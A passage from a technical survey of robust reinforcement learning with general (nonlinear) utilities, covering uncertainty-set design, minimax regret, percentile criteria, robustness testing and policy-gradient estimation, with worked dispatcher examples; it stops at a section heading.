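A policy can perform worse in deployment than in training for several reasons. If the transition probabilities are wrong, the agent spends its time differently than the designers predicted. If a utility parameter, such as a target share, is wrong, the agent behaves as predicted but the designers score its behaviour incorrectly. The features that enter the utility can also be wrong. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the true features for traffic control are commute time, acceleration and the gap between vehicles, but training uses average speed in place of commute time.

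Deployment data can help tell these errors apart. If the agent's occupancy measure differs from the simulated one, the dynamics are probably wrong. If the two match but people judge the behaviour to be worse than its score, the utility or its features are wrong, and measuring the features directly shows which. Errors in the utility are harder to detect because an agent can observe transitions but usually can't observe a reward function, as Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. Oh and Kim (2012) note in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* that designers usually specify rewards by hand.

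Using the wrong feature is formally an error in the utility, because it changes the utility's value at a given occupancy measure. But an uncertainty set that varies only the weights on the training features may not include this error. For example, reweighting average speed does not, in general, turn it into commute time.

A policy that is robust to one kind of error can be worse than the nominal policy under another. Suppose the dispatcher sends a share $p$ of jobs to depot 1, but a road closure diverts each of these jobs to depot 2 with probability $q$. Depot 1 then receives a share $p(1-q)$, and the cost is $(p(1-q)-\xi)^2$, where $\xi$ is the target share. The nominal values are $q=0$ and $\xi=0.8$. The table gives each policy's worst cost when only $\xi$ varies over $[0.5,0.9]$, when only $q$ varies over $[0,0.2]$, and when both vary.

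| Policy | Only the target varies | Only closures vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, p = 0.8 | 0.090 | 0.026 | 0.090 |
| Robust to the target, p = 0.7 | 0.040 | 0.058 | 0.116 |
| Robust to closures, p ≈ 0.889 | 0.151 | 0.008 | 0.151 |
| Robust to both, p ≈ 0.778 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.077 |

The target may be lower than expected, which is a reason to send fewer jobs to depot 1, but possible closures are a reason to send more. The policy robust to both is therefore close to the nominal one and reduces the worst cost by only 14%.

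Neither Chen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues guard against both kinds of error. Combining the two in one set makes the problem harder. Grand-Clément has to assume rectangularity again once transitions are uncertain as well as rewards, and convexity can also fail. If the probability of a transition and the reward for it both equal $t$, the expected reward is $t^2$. At $t=0.5$ this is 0.25, but the average of the values at $t=0$ and $t=1$ is 0.5.

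### Shapes of uncertainty sets

A norm ball contains every parameter within a distance $d_0$ of the nominal value $\hat\xi$. Both Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues suggest this kind of set. Designers have to choose only a distance measure and one number, and an algorithm can easily move a point outside the ball back to its surface. For some balls there is also a shortcut to an approximate worst case, which replaces the cost with its tangent at $\hat\xi$. With $g$ for the gradient of the cost in $\xi$ at that point, the approximate worst case in a Euclidean ball is

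$$\hat\xi+d_0\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

Liu and colleagues derive the general version. The shortcut fails for the nominal policy in the target-share example. With $p=\hat\xi=0.8$, the cost $(p-\xi)^2$ has zero slope at $\xi=\hat\xi$, so the tangent shows no increase in cost, although the worst-case cost is $d_0^2$.

A ball also treats errors in all directions as equally plausible. This rarely makes sense when one parameter is a share and another is a price, unless the designers rescale them first. They can also measure the size of the set in other ways. Liu, Sun and Zheng, for example, use correlation with a proxy reward.

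Linear inequalities define polyhedral sets, which suit designers who know several separate facts. For example, Regan and Boutilier assume in a computing task that giving a server more resources never makes it less useful. If the cost is convex in $\xi$, the worst case over a bounded polyhedral set is at one of its corners, so checking every corner finds it exactly. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for transition probabilities when the set is rectangular across states and the cost is convex in $\lambda$. However, their globally convergent algorithm evaluates every combination of corners at each step, and five corners at each of ten states give $5^{10}$ combinations, or about 9.8 million. They leave reducing this number to future work.

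A finite set might contain one utility for each stakeholder, or one for each reasonable interpretation of the goal. Its worst case is easy to find because an algorithm can evaluate every candidate. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) allows candidates to differ in rewards, transitions and starting distributions at once. If the cost is convex in $\xi$, guarding against the listed parameters also guards against all their weighted averages, so guarding against the targets 0.5 and 0.9 is enough to guard against every target between them. Otherwise, a parameter between two candidates may be worse than both.

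Sets built from data come with a statistical guarantee. Grand-Clément describes intervals around estimated transition probabilities, whose widths depend on the number of observations. If the method for building the set captures the true probabilities 95% of the time, the policy's real return is no lower than its computed worst-case return at least 95% of the time, because the set then includes the true probabilities.

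For utilities, the data usually come from people. Suppose the right share of jobs for depot 1 is the share of customers who prefer it. If 80 of 100 surveyed customers prefer it, the usual 95% interval for that share is about $0.8\pm0.08$. With 25 customers and the same proportion, the interval is about $0.8\pm0.16$. These intervals account for sampling error but not for the designers surveying the wrong customers.

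### How the radius changes the policy

A larger radius doesn't always produce a more robust policy. The sets in the next table have the form $[0.8-r,\ 0.8+r]$, cut off at 0 and 1 because a share can't lie outside that range. The robust policy is always the midpoint of the resulting interval.

| Radius r | Possible targets | Robust p | Worst cost, robust policy | Worst cost, nominal policy | Robust policy's cost at target 0.8 |
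|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.25 | 0.0225 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

With a radius of 0.1 or 0.2, robust training finds the same policy as ordinary training. Both survey intervals above are in this range, so neither would change the dispatcher's policy. The policy changes only when cutting the set off at 1 makes it lopsided.

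The same thing happens in larger problems where the cost is a distance to an uncertain target. For any norm,

$$\max_{\|\xi-\hat\xi\|\le r}\|\lambda-\xi\|=\|\lambda-\hat\xi\|+r.$$

By the triangle inequality, the distance from $\lambda$ to any target $\xi$ in the ball is at most its distance to the nominal target $\hat\xi$ plus the radius. The two are equal when $\xi$ is on the ball's boundary, directly on the far side of $\hat\xi$ from $\lambda$. The radius therefore adds the same amount to every policy's worst distance, so the policy closest to the nominal target is also the robust policy. The same policy is optimal for squared distances, as long as no constraint removes part of the ball. Designers who imitate an expert and put a symmetric ball around the expert's occupancy measure may therefore gain nothing from robust training.

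A symmetric set can still change the policy if the loss is asymmetric. Suppose the loss is the squared error, tripled for overshooting, and the target lies between 0.6 and 1. Setting $3(p-0.6)^2$ equal to $(1-p)^2$ gives the robust policy, $p\approx0.746$, which has a worst-case loss of about 0.064. The nominal policy, $p=0.8$, has a worst-case loss of 0.12.

A set that is too large can lead to a worse policy. If the designers choose $r=0.8$ but the target never leaves $[0.5,1]$, the resulting policy, $p=0.5$, has a worst cost of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the nominal policy. A set can also be so large that every policy has the same worst cost, as in Liu and colleagues' exploration experiment.

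### Regret instead of worst cost

A worst-case objective can also be too cautious because it counts losses that no policy can avoid. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between $p$ and a target of either 0.5 or 0.9, and the higher target adds 0.2 to the loss of every policy. The worst-case loss is then lowest at $p=0.9$, where it equals the unavoidable 0.2. This policy matches the higher target exactly but misses the lower one by 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.16 there.

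Minimax regret compares each policy with the best policy for the same utility:

$$\min_\lambda\max_{\xi\in\Xi}\Big[f_\xi(\lambda)-\min_{\lambda'}f_\xi(\lambda')\Big].$$

The surcharge cancels, so the best policy is $p=0.7$, with a regret of at most 0.04. The definition doesn't depend on expected return, and *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) states it for any unknown utility function. However, the policy's worst total cost is 0.24, compared with 0.2 for the worst-case policy. If the total cost must not exceed 0.2, the worst-case policy is the right choice. Without a surcharge the two criteria agree, because every target has a policy that achieves zero cost.

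Regret is convex in $\lambda$ whenever the original cost is, since the subtracted term doesn't depend on the chosen policy. But the worst $\xi$ is harder to find. When rewards are uncertain, the best achievable return is a maximum of linear functions of the reward, so regret is convex in the reward and may have many local maxima. For general utilities, regret may not be concave in $\xi$ even when the cost is, so convergence proofs that require concavity may not apply.

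Regan and Boutilier find the worst reward with a mixed-integer program that has one yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair. The program is practical only for small problems, though a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives a dynamic programming method for uncertain costs and transitions. The method is exact if the uncertainties are independent.

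Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide what to ask the designers. Each question is whether a reward is above the midpoint of its interval, so either answer halves the interval. The method favours wide intervals at state-action pairs that the current policy, or the best policy for the worst reward, visits often. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, although the total length of the intervals was still 68% of the original. In a computing task with 900 state-action pairs, the questions covered only 12% of the pairs. These results are good evidence that asking about the few parameters that affect the policy can make a set much less restrictive.

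The regret-based policies also had much lower true regret than the worst-case policies. But the rewards in these tests varied independently, which puts the worst-case method at a disadvantage. For every policy, the worst case then puts each reward at the bottom of its interval, so the method makes no use of the upper ends. Testing on a coupled set would make the comparison fairer.

### Using probabilities

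Designers who can say how likely each utility is can instead minimise the average cost over a posterior, their probability distribution over $\xi$ after seeing the data. They can also use a percentile criterion, which minimises the cost level that the policy stays at or below with probability $1-\delta$. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) explains that $\delta=0$ gives the worst case and $\delta=0.5$ the median, and that a small value such as 0.05 is common.

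Suppose the target is 0.5 with probability 20%, 0.8 with probability 70% and 0.9 with probability 10%. The next table compares the policies that each criterion selects, with $\delta=0.2$ for the percentile.

| Criterion | p | Average cost | Cost met with 80% probability | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal target | 0.80 | 0.0190 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| Worst case | 0.70 | 0.0190 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
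| Posterior average | 0.75 | 0.0165 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |
| 80% percentile | 0.85 | 0.0265 | 0.0025 | 0.1225 |

The percentile policy is the least robust to a target of 0.5, because the criterion sets no limit on the cost in the remaining 20% of cases. It suits designers who can tolerate a bad result that often. Averaging is easier to compute, since the average cost is a general utility and needs no search for a worst case. With squared cost, the best $p$ is the average target. With expected return, averaging over rewards is the same as using the average reward, so it corrects the estimate but adds no other protection. Both criteria also depend on accurate probabilities.

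In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) have designers specify several nested sets, each with a confidence level, instead of a full distribution. A designer might be at least 60% sure that the target is in $[0.7,0.9]$ and certain that it is in $[0.5,0.9]$. For $p$ between 0.7 and 0.8, the highest average cost consistent with these beliefs is $0.6(0.9-p)^2+0.4(p-0.5)^2$. This cost is lowest at $p=0.74$, which lies between the worst-case policy and the nominal one.

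Delage and Mannor (2010) show in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* that percentile criteria can be optimised efficiently under some forms of uncertainty but are highly intractable under others. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an alternative by Chen and Bowling called k-of-N, which draws $N$ possible models and averages over the $k$ worst. Depending on $k$ and $N$, it can approximate either CVaR or the worst case.

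Another common approach is to build a set that contains $1-\delta$ of the posterior probability and solve the robust problem for that set. The guarantee is valid but can be much too cautious. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with three outcomes that pay 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is Dirichlet with parameters 10, 10 and 1, so the bad outcome has an average probability of about 5%. For $\delta=0.2$, the worst model in the set gives the bad outcome a probability of 18% and has a return of only 0.025. The paper reports 0.17 for the 20th percentile of the return, though a direct calculation gives about 0.15.

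The set is so conservative because it has to cover errors in every direction, including errors in how probability is divided between the two outcomes with the same reward. Under the posterior, there is only about a 2% chance that the bad outcome's probability exceeds 18%, so designers who asked for 80% confidence get a guarantee that holds with about 98% probability.

### Testing whether a policy is robust

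Liu and colleagues' experiments track whether their algorithms converge. They include no baselines and no utilities held out from training, so they don't show whether the resulting policies are more robust than others. A test of robustness should score policies on utilities that weren't used to train them or to choose the radius. Some of these utilities should lie outside the uncertainty set, because a test that samples only from that set can't check the designers' choice of it. For the dispatcher, the held-out targets could come from a later survey or a different city.

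The most important baseline is a policy trained for the nominal general utility, with the same network, data and tuning effort. Without it, a gain could come from the nonlinear objective or from better training rather than from robustness. Experiments should report both policies' performance under the nominal utility alongside their worst-case performance. The nominal results show how much performance is lost by training for robustness, and they can also reveal a poorly trained baseline, as they did with PPO in Gadot and colleagues' experiments.

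A reward-robust baseline with expected return would show whether the general utility is worth the extra effort. Its reward set should be one designers would plausibly choose, such as a ball around a nominal reward, with its radius tuned as carefully as the general-utility method's. A reward set derived from the tangents of the general utilities would be a poor choice because, in the convex case, it gives the same optimum by construction, so the comparison would only test the algorithms.

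Evaluators must search for the worst case independently of the search used in training. Any search gives only a lower bound on the true worst cost, so a weak one makes a policy look safer than it is. Suppose the policy is $p=0.75$ and the target may lie in $[0.5,0.9]$. A search that starts at the nominal target of 0.8 and moves in the direction of increasing cost ends at 0.9, where the cost is 0.0225. The worst cost is 0.0625, at a target of 0.5. If there are few parameters, evaluators can check a fine grid. If the cost is convex in $\xi$, they can check every corner of a small polyhedral set. Otherwise they should use many starting points and more than one search method, with the same effort for every policy.

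Evaluators should also change the dynamics when they test a utility-robust policy, and the utility when they test a dynamics-robust one. In the road-closure example, evaluators who varied only the target would favour $p=0.7$ and miss that closures make its cost more than twice that of the nominal policy.

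## Computing the gradient of a general utility

An algorithm that trains a policy against a worst case must first be able to improve the policy for one fixed utility in one fixed environment. Bellman's equation does not help when the utility is nonlinear, so most methods follow the gradient of the utility with respect to the policy's parameters. This gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient for a reward that changes during training.

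### The chain rule

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta f(\lambda_\theta)=\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\lambda_\theta(s,a),\qquad c(s,a)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\lambda(s,a)}\ \text{ at }\ \lambda=\lambda_\theta .$$

The number $c(s,a)$ is the rate at which the total cost rises with the time spent on a pair. The other factor looks hard to compute, because a change in one action probability affects every state that follows. But if $c$ were a fixed cost per visit, the same sum would be the gradient of an expected return, and the classical policy gradient theorem already gives a formula for that:

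$$\nabla_\theta f(\lambda_\theta)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)\sum_{t=h}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The inner sum starts at time $h$ because an action can't affect earlier costs. Here $c$ acts as a temporary cost and $-c$ as a temporary reward, which various authors call a pseudo-reward, quasi-reward or shadow reward. The cost $c$ is the slope of the same tangent that Moreno and colleagues use in each round, but here the algorithm takes only one small step before recomputing it.

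In the target-share example, let $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Suppose the target is 0.8 and the current policy has $p=0.5$. The temporary cost of action 1 is then $2(0.5-0.8)=-0.6$, and that of action 2 is zero. Since $dp/d\theta=p(1-p)=0.25$, the gradient is $-0.6\times0.25=-0.15$, so a step downhill raises $p$ toward the target.

The algorithm must hold $c$ constant while it differentiates. A program that differentiates the whole product $c\cdot p=2(p-0.8)p$ gets a slope of $4p-1.6=0.4$ in $p$ instead of $-0.6$, and moves the policy in the wrong direction.

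The factor $1-\gamma$ is easy to leave out. In this example, with $\gamma=0.9$, the expectation in the formula is $-1.5$, and multiplying it by the factor gives the correct value, $-0.15$. Zhang and colleagues don't need the factor in their 2021 paper because they don't normalise $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues normalise $\lambda$ but print the formula without the factor, as do Barakat and colleagues in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*. The resulting gradient points in the right direction but is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times too long. A smaller step size corrects for this, but the step sizes and error bounds in these papers depend on which version of the gradient they refer to.

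*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, which first circulated in 2022, groups the same terms by state:

$$\nabla_\theta f(\lambda_\theta)=\sum_s\mu(s)\sum_a Q_c(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of temporary costs from that pair onwards. This gives the problem a value function again, but a limited one. It measures how good each action is under the current policy, and once the policy changes, so do $c$ and $Q_c$.

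### Estimating the gradient from sampled runs

In practice the algorithm knows neither $\lambda$ nor $c$ and has to estimate both. Liu and colleagues use a standard procedure with two separate sets of runs:

1. Run the current policy $m$ times for $H$ steps and count the visits to each pair, with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ for a visit at time $t$. The average over runs is the estimate $\hat\lambda$.
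2. Evaluate the derivative of $f$ at $\hat\lambda$ to get an estimated temporary cost $\hat c$.
3. Run the same policy another $m'$ times for $H'$ steps, and average the policy-gradient formula over these new runs with $\hat c$ as the cost.

The second set of runs avoids biasing the gradient. If the first set were reused, a run that happened to contain many visits to a pair would also raise or lower the estimated cost of that pair. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* nevertheless proposes reusing the first set and says that nothing extra is needed.

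The size of the bias is easy to work out if each run of the target-share task consists of a single choice. Let $\hat p$ be the fraction of the $m$ runs that chose action 1. With shared runs, the gradient estimate is $2(\hat p-0.8)\,\hat p\,(1-p)$. Since the average of $\hat p^2$ is $p^2+p(1-p)/m$, the estimate averages

$$2p(1-p)\Big[(p-0.8)+\frac{1-p}{m}\Big].$$

The last term is the bias. With ten runs, the average gradient is zero at $p=0.7/0.9\approx0.778$ instead of 0.8, so training settles on the wrong policy. With 100 runs, training settles at $p\approx0.798$. Sharing runs is therefore reasonable with large batches but risky with small ones.

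Fresh runs remove the bias completely here only because $c$ is linear in $\lambda$. With entropy, the temporary cost is minus infinity for any state that the first batch missed. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* adds a small constant $\tau$ to every share before taking the logarithm. This makes the cost finite, but for rare states it is still very sensitive to errors in the share. With $\tau=0.001$, an error of 0.001 in the share of an unvisited state changes its temporary cost by $\log2\approx0.69$.

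### Gradients in the uncertain parameters

A robust method also needs the gradient of the cost with respect to the uncertain parameter $\xi$. If $\xi$ is part of the utility, the first batch of runs is enough to compute this gradient, because $\xi$ doesn't affect where the agent goes. Liu and colleagues therefore evaluate $\nabla_\xi f_\xi(\hat\lambda)$ directly, and can reuse the same $\hat\lambda$ for every value of $\xi$ while the policy is fixed.

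If $\xi$ is part of the transition probabilities, changing it changes the occupancy measure itself. The derivation is then the same as for the policy, except that the derivative acts on the environment's share of a run's probability:

$$\nabla_\xi f(\lambda)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\nabla_\xi\log P_\xi(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)\sum_{t=h+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This again multiplies an estimated cost by a quantity measured along runs, so it needs a second batch of runs. Each time $\xi$ changes, the old runs come from the previous environment, so the algorithm must reweight them or collect new ones. The algorithm also needs a simulator whose transition probabilities it can adjust and differentiate.

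In the road-closure example, suppose the dispatcher sends 80% of jobs to depot 1, closures divert 10% of those, and the target is 0.8. Depot 1 then receives a share of 0.72. The derivative of the squared cost with respect to the target is $-2(0.72-0.8)=0.16$, which we can compute from the observed share. The derivative with respect to the closure probability is $2(0.72-0.8)\times(-0.8)=0.128$. To get the extra factor of $-0.8$, we also need to know how many jobs a closure would affect.

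### What the error bound is worth

Liu and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the policy gradient by

$$\frac{3\ell_\pi^2}{(1-\gamma)^4}\Big[L_\lambda^2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\Big(\frac1m+\gamma^{2H}\Big)+\frac{\ell_\lambda^2}{m'}+\ell_\lambda^2\big(1+H'(1-\gamma)\big)^2\gamma^{2H'}\Big].$$

Here $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ is the number of state-action pairs, $\ell_\pi$ bounds the gradient of the log-probabilities, $\ell_\lambda$ bounds the temporary cost, and $L_\lambda$ bounds how fast that cost changes with $\lambda$. The terms with $1/m$ and $1/m'$ come from random variation between runs, and those with powers of $\gamma$ come from cutting the runs short.

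Suppose $\gamma=0.95$, there are 50 state-action pairs, each batch has 256 runs of 50 steps, and all three constants equal 1. Then $1/m\approx0.0039$ and $\gamma^{2H}\approx0.0059$, so the bracket is about 0.57. The prefactor $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ is 160,000, and the bound is about 272,500.

The same paper proves that the gradient's length is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2=400$ with these constants. An estimator that always returned zero would therefore have a squared error of at most 160,000, which is a better guarantee. Restoring the missing factor of $1-\gamma$ divides both error bounds by 400, so the comparison doesn't change.

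| Runs per batch | Steps per run | Bound, relative to always returning zero |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 1.70 |
| 512 | 50 | 1.40 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 1.11 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.61 |
| 15,400 | 150 | 0.01 |

With runs of 50 steps, the bound is uninformative however much data is used, because the steps after the cutoff hold 7.7% of the discounted weight. For the same total number of steps, doubling the length of the runs helps much more than doubling their number. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% of the maximum gradient length takes about 4.6 million steps for a single gradient (last row).

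The real error is usually far smaller than the bound. The proof uses an upper limit of 1 for the variance of the occupancy measured in one run, but in the target-share example with $p=0.7$ and $\gamma=0.95$ the variance is about 0.011. So the bound is useful for deciding how to divide effort between more runs and longer ones, but not for certifying a gradient or choosing a batch size. A better check is to repeat the estimate with independent batches and see how much the results differ. An occasional batch of much longer runs can reveal the truncation error.

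The bound for a utility parameter is much tighter. If the corresponding constant is 1, the bound is $1/m+\gamma^{2H}\approx0.0098$, with no prefactor and no dependence on the number of pairs. The typical error is therefore at most about 0.1.

### From a min-max problem to visit counts

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered the chain rule but decided against estimating $\lambda$ because estimates of distributions over large spaces converge very slowly. Instead, they expressed the gradient as the solution of a min-max problem over a temporary reward and a direction of change in the policy. They proved that the error of this estimate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ over $n$ runs. But the algorithm has to solve a new min-max problem for every gradient, and the temporary reward still has one entry for each state-action pair.

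In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues went back to the chain rule and counted visits, and they also reduced the number of runs. After one large batch, their algorithm uses small batches from each new policy to estimate how much $\lambda$ and the gradient have changed, and adds the changes to the earlier estimates. To measure a change, it estimates the previous policy's occupancy from the new policy's runs by multiplying each visit by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the actions so far.

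These ratios can become very large. If the previous policy is 10% more likely to take each action, the weight after 50 steps is $1.1^{50}\approx117$, and a few runs dominate the estimate. Earlier methods of this kind assumed that the weights would not grow too large. Zhang and colleagues limit the length of each update, which keeps consecutive policies close enough for the assumption to hold.

Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, simplified the method further. They divide each gradient estimate by its length, so the step size alone determines how far the policy moves. Their algorithm needs only one run per iteration and no large batches, and the number of samples it needs depends on the target accuracy in the same way as before.

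*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* has a correct theorem, but its printed algorithm has two faults and the paper reports no experiments. The algorithm's rule for learning occupancy uses the next state where the flow equation uses the previous one, the same mistake as in Gadot and colleagues' rule. Its rule for learning $Q_c$ assumes the agent will take the next action with the lowest $Q_c$, but the theorem requires the value of the policy the agent follows.

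### Large state spaces

A table of visit counts becomes useless when most states appear once or never. Learning the occupancy with a neural network is also harder than learning a value function, because the agent observes the later states that a value depends on, while a state's occupancy depends on all the states that could have come before it, and a single run shows only one of them.

Barakat, Fatkhullin and He fit the occupancy $\lambda$ by least squares as a weighted sum of known features. The 2025 version of *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* criticises this approach because the regression weights each state by its probability of being the starting state. If a robot always starts in the same place, the regression fits the occupancy only there. The guarantee also worsens in proportion to the reciprocal of the smallest starting probability, which is at least the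 number of states.

That paper's own method fits the state occupancy by maximum likelihood. It chooses a family of distributions $p_\omega$, such as a neural network or a mixture of Gaussians, and picks the parameters $\omega$ that make the observed states most probable:

$$\hat\omega=\arg\max_\omega\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p_\omega(s_i).$$

Multiplying $p_{\hat\omega}(s)$ by the policy's known action probabilities gives $\hat\lambda(s,a)$, and the algorithm only needs its value at pairs that appear in the second batch. The samples $s_i$ should be independent draws from the discounted occupancy. They can be generated by stopping each run with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step and keeping the last state, which takes 20 steps per sample on average at $\gamma=0.95$.

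The error bound depends on the number of parameters $k$ and not on the number of states. With probability $1-\delta$, the absolute errors in $\hat\lambda$ sum to at most

$$6\sqrt{\frac{12\,k\,\log(2\lceil Bn\rceil/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $B$ depends on the chosen family. The sum can never exceed 2, so the bound is informative only when it is below 2. With $k=100$, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that takes about 170,000 samples. The bound also assumes that the family contains the true occupancy, which designers can rarely check for a neural network.

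Barakat and colleagues tested the method on learning from demonstrations, with five random seeds. Visit counts worked fairly well in a gridworld with 100 states, but maximum likelihood did much better with 1,000 and 10,000 states. It also beat counts on a discretised version of a continuous navigation task. Counting was infeasible in a StarCraft II battle, so that test had no baseline. Barakat and colleagues call these experiments a proof of concept. The results are better evidence that the method runs in large spaces than that it competes with specialised imitation methods.

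*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, from November 2026, exploits known structure in the environment instead. It considers tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which the transition probabilities have the form $\phi(s,a)^\top M\,\psi(s')$ with known features $\phi$ and $\psi$ and an unknown matrix $M$. The occupancy at step $h$ is then

$$\lambda_h(s,a)=\pi_h(a\mid s)\;\omega_{h-1}^\top M\,\psi(s),$$

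where $\omega_{h-1}$ is the average of $\phi$ at the previous step. The algorithm only has to estimate $M$ and one short vector per step, however many states there are.

The simpler version of the algorithm averages $\phi$ over fresh runs. The more efficient version reuses all past runs, although older policies produced them. For each state, it learns to predict the average features the agent will have at a later step if the agent follows the current policy from there. Like a value function, this prediction is about the future, so the algorithm can learn it by regression from any stored transition. Averaging the predictions over the starting states gives $\omega$. In effect, this avoids the difficulty of learning from previous states. The paper also covers linear MDPs, where $\psi$ is unknown.

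The next table gives the number of samples or runs each method needs to reach an error of $\epsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The error is the gradient norm for convergence to a stationary point and the utility gap for convergence to a global optimum.

| Method | Estimate of λ | Near a stationary point | Near the global optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Reweighted counts | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
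| Barakat and colleagues, 2023 | Reweighted counts | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Barakat and colleagues, 2023 | Least squares | $\epsilon^{-4}$, plus a fixed error | No result |
| Barakat and colleagues, 2025 | Maximum likelihood | $k\,\epsilon^{-4}$ | $k\,\epsilon^{-4}$ |
| *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, fresh runs | Known features | No separate result | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
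| *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, reused runs | Known features | No separate result | $\epsilon^{-2}$, plus a fixed error |

The maximum-likelihood paper gives its stationary-point result as $k\,\epsilon^{-2}$, but its $\epsilon$ limits the squared length of the gradient. The comparable figure, when $\epsilon$ limits the length itself, is $k\,\epsilon^{-4}$. Halving that limit then takes 16 times as much data, compared with eight times for $\epsilon^{-3}$.

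The global results in the first, second and fourth rows require the utility being maximised to be concave and the policy to be flexible enough that its parameters correspond locally one to one with occupancy measures. Tabular policies meet the second condition, which Barakat and colleagues say is delicate to relax. Their estimate of $\lambda$ therefore extends to large spaces more convincingly than their guarantee of a global optimum.

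The 2026 paper replaces this condition with known features and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions so that the agent explores. According to that paper, Moreno and colleagues had achieved $\epsilon^{-2}$ with exploration in 2025, but only for tabular problems. The new guarantees also require the temporary cost of a pair to depend on the occupancy of only a few pairs. Entropy meets this requirement once it is smoothed with $\tau$, but the feature-coverage objective does not, because the least-covered direction depends on everything the agent does.

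### Utilities that need only a few totals

A nonlinear utility doesn't require an estimate of $\lambda$ if it depends on $\lambda$ only through a few expected returns, as with a welfare function over several groups or a cap on an expected cost. The algorithm can estimate those returns in the usual way, and the temporary reward is then a weighted sum of known rewards.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use this for tasks where the return $V_i$ from each of several secondary rewards $c_i$ must reach a threshold $b_i$. They add a quadratic penalty for falling short. Differentiating their objective gives the temporary reward

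$$r(s,a)+\sum_i\max\{\nu_i+\beta(b_i-V_i),\,0\}\;c_i(s,a),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\nu_i$ is a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts between rounds. If the threshold is 10, the current return is 8, $\nu_i=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the secondary reward gets a weight of 2. Its weight falls to 1 when the policy reaches the threshold and to zero at a return of 12.

Because this is an ordinary reward at each step, Lu and colleagues could use PPO without changing how it estimates gradients. On simulated robot-control tasks with safety constraints, the method performed about as well as heavily engineered algorithms built for such constraints. For policies stored as tables and for a simple class of parametric ones, they prove that the final policy is close to optimal, so designers don't have to deploy a mixture of earlier policies. Their guarantee requires a number of gradient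 evaluations proportional to $\epsilon^{-6}$, which is much worse than the rates in the table.

Entropy and imitation of an expert's full occupancy measure have no such shortcut, because the temporary cost of a state depends on how much time the agent spends in that state.

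## Training against uncertain transition dynamics

To train a policy against uncertain dynamics, Chen and colleagues keep the utility fixed, let an adversary choose the transition probabilities, and try to solve

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\xi\in\Xi}\ f(\lambda^{\pi,\xi}),$$

where $\lambda^{\pi,\xi}$ is the occupancy measure of policy $\pi$ in the environment with transition probabilities $\xi$. Both of their algorithms assume that $f$ is convex in $\lambda$.

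Even so, the problem is not convex in the policy, as with known dynamics. It is not concave in the dynamics either, because $\lambda$ contains products of transition probabilities. Suppose an agent starts in a costly state, stays there with probability $q$ at each step, and otherwise leaves permanently. Its share of time in that state is $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma q)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the share is 0.1 at $q=0$ and 1 at $q=1$, but 0.18 at $q=0.5$, below the endpoint average of 0.55. A cost that is linear in $\lambda$ is therefore convex in $q$. In general, an adversary that follows the gradient uphill may stop at an environment other than the worst one.

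General utilities have no robust Bellman equation, so Chen and colleagues use gradients to optimize both the policy and the transition dynamics.

### The two-phase algorithm

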